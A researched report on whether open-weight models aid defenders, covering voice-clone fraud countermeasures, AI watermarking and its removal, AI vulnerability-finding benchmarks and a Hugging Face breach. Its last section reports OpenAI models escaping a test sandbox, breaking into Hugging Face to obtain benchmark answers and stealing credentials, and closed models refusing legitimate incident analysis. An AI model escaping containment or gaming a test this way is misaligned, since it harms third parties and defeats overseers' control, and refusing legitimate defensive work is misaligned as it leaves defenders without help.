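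- OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, uses sensors in a microphone to check that a living person is speaking, then marks the recording as human. It needs no generator.

Pindrop received a separate recognition award for a detector that checks calls in two-second pieces. The FTC judged proposals rather than results from ordinary use, so the awards are not evidence that any of these defences has reduced fraud. DeFake cannot protect recordings that are already public, and OriginStory would help with calls only if phones and phone networks supported it. Audio watermarks such as Meta's AudioSeal are added when the generator produces the speech.

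Some phone companies have built detection into calls. In 2025, the South Korean operator LG Uplus added a warning about synthetic voices to its calling app. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones instead looks for conversation patterns typical of fraud, such as pressure to move money. It can therefore warn about a human impersonator as well as a clone, and its developers did not need open voice models. Google leaves the feature off by default for calls, which limits how many people it protects. Neither company has published a controlled comparison of losses with and without its warning.

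### Voices as passwords

Some banks identify callers by comparing their voices with a stored voiceprint. In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. In November 2024, the BBC reported that one of its journalists had used a clone to pass the voice checks of two other British banks. Cox used a closed service, so keeping model weights private would not have prevented his experiment.

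UK Finance nevertheless calls voice biometrics an effective tool against telephone banking fraud. Losses from this fraud fell by 53% in 2025, and cases fell by 22% to 2,904. These accounts are compatible, because most criminals who phone a bank may still use stolen personal details and their own voice. A voiceprint check stops them even if it doesn't stop a good clone. UK Finance also attributes part of the decline to customers using telephone banking less, and it does not report how many rejected callers used synthetic speech.

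Banks could add a synthetic-speech detector to the voice check, but detectors that fail on speech from new systems would miss some cloned voices. A bank can instead require confirmation in its app or with a physical security device before it moves money. Neither method depends on the caller's voice, so neither needs a detector trained on open generators. No public register records which banks have stopped using voiceprints or how their losses changed afterwards.

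### Checking the request instead of the voice

A call-back rule requires someone who receives an unexpected request for money to hang up and phone the person or company on a number they already have. Caller ID is not enough, since criminals can fake it. The FBI also advises families to agree on a secret word. Both precautions work against human impersonators and against clones that no detector recognises.

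A similar check stopped an attempt to defraud Ferrari in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that an executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential acquisition. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. One case doesn't show how often people remember to ask such a question, especially when they think a child is in danger, and there are no public figures on how much money these checks have saved.

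Banks can intervene even when the victim believes the caller. A British system called Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when a customer appears to be acting under a criminal's influence. UK Finance credits the protocol with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025, though that is the banks' own estimate and covers every kind of fraud.

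The clearest record of money protected comes from efforts to stop transfers after victims have sent them. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to criminals who had deceived it by email. The FBI had flagged the receiving account a month earlier, so the banks questioned the transfer and recalled the money. The same process could recover money after a call that used a cloned voice, because it depends on where the payment went and how quickly the victim reports the fraud.

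British rules also give banks a financial reason to prevent these payments. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most victims who authorise a domestic transfer to a criminal. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered. Reimbursement reduces the harm to the victim, but the criminal still has the money.

The British figures are consistent with payment controls helping. In 2020, scams that redirected a payment from its intended recipient, including impersonation and false invoices, made up more than half of the £421 million that customers lost by authorising payments to criminals. In 2025, they cost £139 million, just under a quarter of a larger total. UK Finance attributes the fall to investment in prevention and public awareness, and says that name checks and payment warnings are well suited to preventing this kind of fraud. But criminals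 may also have moved to investment, romance and purchase scams, where a name check does not help because the victim intends to pay the account that receives the money. Losses from each of these three reached a record in 2025, and total losses from authorised payments rose by 19%.

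## Can watermarks work when anyone can modify the generator?

A watermark is a hidden signal that someone deliberately adds to generated content so that a matching detector can recognise it later. Checking for a watermark, when there is one, can be far more reliable than looking for traces that a generator leaves by accident, as other detectors do. But a person running an open model on their own computer can choose not to add one.

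When Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the accompanying code put an invisible watermark in every picture. Defenders could look for it from the first day, but only in pictures from people who had not changed that part of the code.

### Where the mark goes

Stable Diffusion's code added its watermark by slightly changing the picture after the model had generated it. This step is separate from the model, so someone with the weights can leave it out. A closed service can add the same kind of mark on its own servers before the customer receives the picture, so the customer has to damage the mark to get rid of it.

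A developer can also build the mark into the random choices a generator makes. Tree-Ring, which Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, hides a pattern of rings in the random noise an image model starts from. The detector runs the generator backwards on a picture to estimate its starting noise, then looks for the rings. Google DeepMind's SynthID Text uses a secret key to choose among several suitable words as a language model writes.

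Both methods work through the program that runs the model and leave the weights unchanged. Someone with the weights can therefore start from ordinary noise or pick words the usual way, and the output will contain no mark. Changing the program's settings may also weaken the mark. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how words are picked. Users of an open model control all of those settings.

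The remaining option is to train the mark into the weights. For Stable Signature (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues retrained the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture it produced contained the same hidden string of bits. The detector identified more than 90% of pictures even after 90% of the image was cropped away, with a false positive rate below one in a million. Users cannot remove this mark by leaving out a step in the code, because the decoder cannot make a picture without it.

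Someone with the weights can remove a watermark built into the decoder by replacing the decoder or training it further. Stable Diffusion's original decoder is public, so an unmarked replacement already exists for any model that uses the same latent space. Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature Is Unstable* (2024) that further training can remove the watermark without noticeably reducing picture quality. However, most LoRAs change the part of the model that removes noise and leave the decoder unchanged, so a watermark there could have survived in many of the variants people download to depict real people. Like a detector, though, it would do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes.

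### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT opened to the public. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.

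A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector counts them and calculates

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list and g is the number of green tokens in the text. γT is the number of green tokens to expect by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number.

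Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 80 green tokens. An unmarked text would have 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The count is 30 above average, so z is about 4.9. Roughly one unmarked text in two million would score that high.

If someone rewrites half of the text without knowing the key, the 100 original tokens still include about 40 green ones, but the 100 new tokens include only about 25. With 65 green tokens in all, z falls to about 2.4, a score that about one unmarked text in 140 would reach. The real drop would be somewhat larger, because each green list depends on the preceding text, so a new token can change the list for the next token. Longer texts are more robust. If half of an 800-token text were rewritten, z would be 4.9 again.

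This test largely avoids the false alarms that make other detectors impractical for scanning uploads. Flagging texts with z above 4 gives a false positive rate of about 0.003%. Among 99,900 genuine items, the test would flag about three, whereas the image detector in the earlier example flagged 4,995. This rate assumes that each token is an independent draw, which is not true of very repetitive text. The test catches only text marked with the right key, so it would miss every fake from an unmarked generator.

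### SynthID Text and its effect on quality

SynthID Text uses a tournament instead of a green list, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The program draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities. It gives each candidate a number calculated from the key and the preceding tokens, then runs knockout rounds in which the higher number wins. The detector recalculates the numbers for a text's tokens and averages them, and a high average suggests the text is watermarked.

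In one configuration, the tournament does not change the probability of any single response. It only replaces the random numbers that would otherwise settle the choice. Another configuration gives a stronger signal but alters the probabilities. In both, the mark is weak when the model has little choice, as in computer code and short factual answers.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of SynthID Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the number a program uses to start its random choices. On programming tasks, it reduced the share of correct answers by three percentage points for one model and by too little to measure for the other. The detector performed close to chance on code, so the watermark was of little use there.

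Google had run a much larger comparison of marked and unmarked responses, using nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and found no significant difference in users' ratings. But outsiders cannot repeat it, because neither Google nor Anthropic has released matching outputs with and without the mark. Nemecek and colleagues could run their own comparison because they used models with public weights. Open models have therefore helped people check watermarking, even though it doesn't work on an open model if the user turns it off.

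### Marks that stay in an open language model

Some researchers are trying to train text watermarks into the weights, so that an open model produces marked text however people run it. The mark then has to survive fine-tuning, merging with the weights of other models, and quantising, which means storing the weights less precisely so that a model fits on a smaller computer. Users normally make these changes to open models, and not necessarily to remove the watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods available in early 2025 against such changes and found none durable.

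Later watermarks hold up better when the model is modified. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes one trained to withstand changes to the model's weights. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, a detector caught 70% of marked texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. After 1,500 steps, it caught 37%, compared with 23%. A 5% false positive rate would be too high for scanning uploads even without fine-tuning, and after 1,500 steps the detector would also miss almost two-thirds of marked texts.

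*MarkTune* (2025) tries to reduce the loss of text quality. It builds on GaussMark, which makes small secret changes to a model's weights and later tests whether a text fits those changes. MarkTune trains the model to produce a stronger signal while penalising declines in writing quality. The resulting watermark was nearly as detectable as those added while a model runs, did not lower scores on other tasks, and withstood edits to the text and attacks on the weights.

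*OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark into the final layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible token. The watermark preserved text quality and survived paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than earlier methods. But it does not yet have a detection test with statistical guarantees, so users cannot calculate a false positive rate in advance as they can with a green list.

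These results are encouraging for marking an open model's ordinary output, but less reassuring about determined abusers. A mark in Llama 3 would have had to survive whatever changes removed the safeguards from the versions CopyCop probably used. Anyone making such a version could also try to remove the mark. CopyCop could instead have chosen an older model that never had one.

Watermarks can sometimes pass from one model to another. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned language model can show statistical traces of a watermark even when only 5% of its training text was marked. In some cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in a million. A closed developer could use this to check whether someone trained an open model on its output, which is a different task from recognising individual fakes.

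### Open tools for closed generators

An open watermarking tool is different from an open generator. In October 2024, Google published a paper in *Nature* on its watermarking tool, SynthID Text, and released code that works with many open language models. A company can use the code with its own secret key, whether or not it publishes its model's weights.

The most prominent outside user of SynthID Text is Anthropic, a Google competitor with closed models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID Text, one of a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 to comply with European law and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. Because Google had shared its method openly, Anthropic could use one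 already tested on millions of users, and neither company had to release a generator.

Meta has published similar tools for other media. AudioSeal, from early 2024, uses one network to add a faint signal to speech and another to detect it. The second network checks each tiny slice of sound, so it can find a few seconds of cloned speech inside a longer genuine recording. Video Seal, from December 2024, spreads a hidden message across the frames of a video that should survive the compression platforms apply to uploads. Anyone can use either tool without telling Meta, so there is no reliable count of the services that use them.

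Some developers of open generators include a watermarking tool with the model. Sesame, a voice technology company, included one with its speech model CSM-1B in March 2025. In a note in the code, the company asks users to keep the watermark in place, but they can ignore the request.

#### Should the detector be public?

Publishing SynthID Text's method gives away little, because the detector doesn't work without the secret key. AudioSeal is more exposed, because attackers can test altered recordings on its public detector. In its developers' own tests, attackers with the detector's weights could remove the mark much more easily than those without them. A company can reduce this risk by training a private version.

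A public tool for adding marks also lets someone put an "AI-generated" mark on a genuine recording to discredit it. *PP-Mark* (2026) proposes an image watermark meant to resist such forgery while letting anyone check a picture without relying on one company's service.

Keeping the detector behind an interface is a compromise, but it also matters what the interface reports. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to report a confidence score instead of a yes or no, so that outsiders can measure how well a mark survives editing. An attacker could use the same score to see how close they were to removing the mark.

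### What the removal results leave possible

Most watermarks survive light editing, but no widely used one survives every alteration. A review by Nemecek and colleagues found that paraphrasing and translation make text watermarks much harder to detect, and Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. Image watermarks can also be removed. In a contest at NeurIPS 2024, the winning team removed them from 95.7% of the images with little visible damage.

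Attackers may also trust tools that don't work. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing Claude's watermark had received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can resist every attack if the attacker can do two things. The first is to tell whether a changed output is still a good response to the original request. The second is to make random changes that often preserve quality and, repeated enough times, can lead to any part of the range of good responses.

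The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. A request usually has a great many good responses, and a detector that rarely flags unmarked material must treat almost all of them as unmarked. An attacker who changes the original enough, while keeping it a good response, will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as capable as the one that made the original. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to remove three text watermarks with only a small loss of quality.

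Open models make it easier to alter marked output from a closed service. This takes another model, and an unmarked open model can do it on a personal computer without anyone watching. Releasing a generator can therefore weaken watermarks on other companies' generators as well as on the released one.

The theorem doesn't rule out every useful watermark. Its conditions may not hold where quality is hard to judge, as in a long technical argument that the attacker doesn't understand. Each change also takes computing time, so removing the mark can cost more than the content is worth to the attacker. Developers can also design marks to survive particular kinds of damage, such as cropping and compression, which is enough when nobody is trying to remove them.

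#### Careless users and honest publishers

People who favour watermarks reply that many users never try to remove them. CopyCop's operators left chatbot instructions in some of their articles, so they probably wouldn't have rewritten every article to remove a hidden mark. Detecting the majority of fakes, which are made carelessly, would be useful even if skilled attackers escaped.

This argument works best for closed services, where the mark is present unless someone removes it. With an open model, a careless user leaves a mark only if the software they downloaded adds one by default. Many people use open models through third-party programs and websites, so the choices of the people who build those matter more than the original developer's.

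Watermarks also help people who want others to know how they made something. A news agency might label an AI-made illustration, or a company might need to show that an advertisement follows the rules. Many publishers attach signed metadata, a record stored in the file alongside the picture, using an industry standard called C2PA. Social networks often delete this metadata on upload, but a watermark can survive and link the picture back to its record.

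Watermarks can also mislead. A picture without one may still be AI-generated, because not every generator adds them. A watermark doesn't show that AI did all the work, either. Anthropic's test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that a person wrote and Claude heavily edited.

### How many generators add a mark

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) checked 50 widely used image generators in early 2025. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, examined the files and read any documentation and code they could find. Nineteen generators, or 38%, added some kind of machine-readable mark.

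| How people use the generator | Number checked | Any machine-readable mark | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the model's developer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App or website using a model from a named outside developer | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App or website that does not name its model | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the marks were metadata, which is easy to delete. Only eight generators used an invisible watermark, and five of those put it in only some of their pictures. Four generators, or 8%, automatically added a visible label. Five more offered one that users could turn off, in some cases by paying.

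Rijsbosch and colleagues tried five popular models through Hugging Face's own interface, including three versions of Stable Diffusion, and found no watermark from any of them. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, did watermark pictures made through its own service, DreamStudio. The software that ran the models on Hugging Face didn't add a watermark, so nobody had to attack one to get unmarked pictures.

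Six services that didn't mention watermarks in their documentation still used the default one from the open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs rely on. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that if the few companies behind the most popular models built in a more durable watermark, other services would have it unless they deliberately removed it.

Their count may be too low, because they had detectors for only two kinds of invisible watermark. It was also made before the marking laws took effect. The best later figure is for commitments to mark content, not actual marking. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed a European code on labelling AI content, according to the European Commission, but only 95 signatures were for the section on marking and detection. Those signatories include Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have all published model weights.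 None of the ten AI companies that the Commission names as examples for this section is Chinese, although DeepSeek, Z.AI and others in China publish widely used open models.

### What the laws require of open models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as artificial. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026), so both groups must now comply. A company that doesn't can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

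The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. For images, audio and video, signatories normally add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text cannot carry metadata, so they watermark any text longer than 200 tokens, the length used in the green-list example. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the code's drafters, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Signatories must also offer a free detector, but they may restrict access to text detectors, which are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so people can check content without trying each company's detector.

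The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the law requires an open-source system, such as a complete image app, to mark its output like any other system. A company that publishes only a model or another component has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to build in a mark.

According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. In the final code, marking at the model level is optional. Signatories normally have to prohibit people from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems and models they need only describe leaving the marks in place as good practice. These looser terms are easier to reconcile with open licences and with the poor durability of existing marks. They also mean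 that someone can download a model whose developer had no duty to mark it and use it to make unmarked fakes.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect at the start of August 2026, after state senator Josh Becker worked with European lawmakers on common rules (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes an amended version, in force since 30 September. It covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, whereas the original covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. These producers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where this is technically feasible, make it extremely hard to remove, and provide a free tool for checking it. The law does not cover text.

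California also has rules for people who modify a system under licence. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies. But providers don't have to look for violations, and the developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it.

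Sites that distribute models are easier to identify, and California amended its law in 2025 to cover them as well. Starting in January 2027, the amendment as passed will bar sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly hosting a generative system that does not add the required disclosure. That would give Hugging Face and Civitai a reason to check the systems they host, but it would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

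## Do open language models help defenders find and fix software flaws?

Language models can read program code and look for mistakes in it. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in this area. Models have since become far better at finding flaws. Open models now find real ones, but so do closed models, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it.

### From a suspicion to a fix

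An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. A harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It selects which code to give the model, runs the model's commands and records what the model has examined.

Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a 256-byte space without checking the name's length. An agent may notice the missing check and trace the code backwards to see whether an outsider could supply the name. It then builds the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, and runs it on a file containing a 300-byte name. If the sanitizer stops the program, the flaw is real. Otherwise, an earlier part of the program may have shortened the name, and the agent can look for another way to get a long name to the copying code.

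To fix the flaw, the agent adds a length check, rebuilds the program and opens the same file again. The program should now reject the name without crashing. The agent also runs the project's existing tests to see whether ordinary files still open. A bad patch can pass both checks if it blocks this one file but leaves another way to reach the same code, or if it breaks a feature that has no test. So a maintainer, someone who looks after the project's code, still has to read the patch.

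An agent looking for software flaws may be wrong about most of its suspicions, but it can test each one and discard those that cause no crash before anyone has to look. The maintainer can then repeat any crash it finds, regardless of whether the model is weak or strong. Nobody can run a similar test on a suspicious photograph. In the earlier example of a platform scanning uploads, fewer than 2% of the items the detector flagged were fake, and people had to check them. Software fixes also last longer than image detectors, because a length check keeps working whatever model the attacker uses.

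Some serious flaws don't cause a crash. A website might show a customer's record to anyone who changes the customer number in the address, because the programmer forgot to check who was asking. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. An agent can log in as one user and request another user's record, but it may be unable to determine whether the site's owners meant the record to be public.

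#### From crashes to confirmed flaws

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses crashes to score how well agents make inputs that trigger known software flaws. Its 1,507 tasks are based on flaws that people had already found and fixed in 188 projects. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in August 2026, succeeded in 84.5% of the tasks, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026). Anthropic's closed Fable 5 scored 83.8%.

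Triggering a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, and an agent's success rate also depends on how much information it gets about the flaw beforehand. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, reports that one older model's success rate ranges from 3.45% with the least information to 17.12% with the most.

CyberGym also let agents search for new flaws. The agents produced 759 crashes in versions of programs that already had the relevant fix. Of those crashes, 35 still occurred in the latest versions, and people who examined them confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. noze calculates that this is about 84 crashes for every confirmed flaw and warns security teams to plan for the checking. But a computer can rerun all 759 inputs on the latest versions automatically, which would leave people only 35 crashes to examine, or about four for each new flaw.

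### What GLM has found

Z.ai opened a public register of flaws on the day it announced GLM-5.3. By 18 August, according to noze, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. Z.ai had made 53 of the findings public and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, which normally means the details stay private while maintainers prepare a fix.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes all 2,436 flaws as verified. Outsiders could examine only the 53 that are public, about 2% of the total, and must take the word of Z.ai and its partners for the rest. noze gives no number of fixes. The total therefore counts the flaws Z.ai and its partners reported finding, and is very little evidence of how much safer the software has become.

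GLM-5.3 may not have found all the flaws by itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai credits the discoveries to its "GLM models", which include earlier versions. People also did a good deal of the work. The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537.

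These findings are also weak evidence for open release, because Z.ai had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights. It planned to withhold them for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. Some partners may have used the public weights of earlier GLM models, but GLM-5.3 itself was still a closed model when it found any flaws reported by then. Its weights have since become public, so anyone can now use it to search for flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that people can also use it to build exploits.

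Closed models have found even more flaws. Defenders in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to maintainers after outside experts have checked them. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

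### How much depends on the model?

#### Semgrep's tests

In June 2026, the security company Semgrep tested whether models could find IDOR flaws in real open-source applications. It scored them by F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds. A model does well only if both are high. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives these results:

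| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Semgrep's own | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Minimal | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (closed) | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Codex | 20% |

GLM-5.2 did better than the closed models that ran without Semgrep's harness, and it cost about $0.17 per flaw found. The other four open models scored between 17% and 23%. But GPT-5.5's score tripled with Semgrep's harness, which lists every address where the application accepts requests and sends the model to each in turn. The harness made more difference than the choice between GLM-5.2 and Claude.

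GLM-5.2 lost its lead when Semgrep reran the benchmark in August with newer models for *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). The table converts the new percentages into results for an application with 100 real flaws.

| Model | Real flaws found, of 100 | False alarms | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 59 | 21 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 35 | 9 | $0.08 |
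| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 3 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 14 | 7 | $1.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 3 | $0.15 |

The GLM models raised few false alarms but missed more than four-fifths of the flaws. They were much cheaper than Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Luna found more than twice as many flaws for less money. A defender who can use any model would have little reason to choose GLM for this task, except to keep the code on their own machines.

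GLM-5.2's F1 also fell from 39% in June to 26.8% in August, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than its predecessor. Semgrep said that results vary from run to run and planned to repeat the tests. *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep's audit of its own benchmark, found that some of the extra flaws models caught appeared in only one or two of five runs. Small differences in these tables therefore mean little, but the gap between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 is too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation.

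Researchers at CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

#### Iozzo's comparison

The security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo tested models on a flaw in crackaddr, a function in the mail program Sendmail. The flaw, public since 2003, is hard to spot because a reader has to follow how the program's state changes as it reads an address one character at a time. Iozzo used the original code, a rewritten version, a compiled version and a compiled version that a program had deliberately scrambled.

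In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo (2026) first ran five open models and Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's Claude Code. Four of the open models did significantly worse than Opus. They took more steps to find the flaw and less often wrote a small test program to check whether an input would trigger it. They also switched sooner to fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash.

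The remaining open model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus on all four versions. It has the same base model as GLM-5, one of the four models that did badly, so the difference came from Z.ai's further training. Iozzo also ran each model ten times on each version with a harness that guided its analysis, and found that the harness closed most of the gap for the other open models.

A defender with an older open model may therefore gain more from a good harness than from the next model release. But Iozzo studied only one flaw, and every model recognised the original crackaddr code from its training data. The other versions of the code are better tests, though the harness designer still knew what the models were supposed to find.

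#### Searching without knowing the answer

In April 2026, Semgrep gave three leading closed models and two open ones the code containing two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. None of the five found either flaw without extremely revealing hints, according to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Security engineer Niels Provos reached the opposite conclusion in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), after reproducing findings like those of Mythos with ordinary commercial models and an open-source harness called IronCurtain. The security vendor Aikido reports in *Mythos vs harness* that Provos's harness found an 18-year-old flaw in a popular library and got comparable results after a switch to GLM-5.1.

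The two sets of results are compatible if the harness matters as much as Iozzo and Semgrep found. Someone who already knows about a flaw may unintentionally build a harness that leads a model towards it. A fairer test would finalize the harness in advance, run it on code with no known flaws, and count the confirmed flaws and the hours people spent checking.

Eddie Zhang's test came closer to that. He tried several tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anyone had published a description or fix that a model could have learned from. As PentesterLab (2026) recounts, closed frontier models found the flaw inconsistently. An autonomous agent called Strix worked for almost 12 hours and missed it. A local model with a simple harness found it every time, because the harness went through every code file one by one. This is good evidence that a defender can manage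 without the strongest model, but again it concerns only one flaw.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test of automatic repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA had planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so it knew what the systems should find.

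According to results DARPA announced in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. The planted flaws make the scoring reliable, but they may differ from the mistakes programmers make by accident, so the 18 real flaws matter more.

The teams in the contest relied mainly on closed models, which they combined with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their services. The teams used open-weight models less, but Team Atlanta, the winner, trained a small version of Meta's Llama to pick out the code its system needed to write a patch.

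The contest made the teams' code public. The security company Trail of Bits, which came second, adapted its system, Buttercup, to run on a laptop, though it still relies on commercial models. But in 2026, researchers on the OSS-CRS project reported that the published systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because they depended on cloud infrastructure set up for the contest. The researchers moved Team Atlanta's system to a framework that runs on ordinary machines and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

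GitHub has also released a harness, the Taskflow Agent, which identifies what an attacker could reach before it looks for flaws. *GitHub's Open-Source AI Scanner Found 91 Real Vulnerabilities in Major Projects* reports that it found 91 confirmed flaws in more than 40 projects. As with SynthID Text, defenders benefited from a tool that its developer shared, without anyone having to release a model's weights.

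### The Hugging Face intrusion

The strongest example of open weights helping defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face. Its staff needed a model to investigate the attack, but the closed models they tried refused to do much of the work.

The attack began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could build exploits, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left out the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software through a program called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them, as OpenAI (2026) later explained.

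OpenAI models uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and used it to run their code on a system that processes users' datasets. They then stole credentials and moved into other parts of the network over a weekend. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

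Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped staff notice an intrusion. Staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them failed attempts or decoys, to work out what the attackers had done. They first sent the material to closed models through commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one.

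The staff then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, decode the attackers' programs and list the credentials the attackers had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The attack data and the stolen credentials also never left the company. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for just over three weeks when the attack began.

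#### How far one case goes

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can stop legitimate defenders during an emergency, and that an open model can be used instead. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it. Graphistry, which makes software for investigations, had also tested GLM-5.2 on such work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as leading American models.

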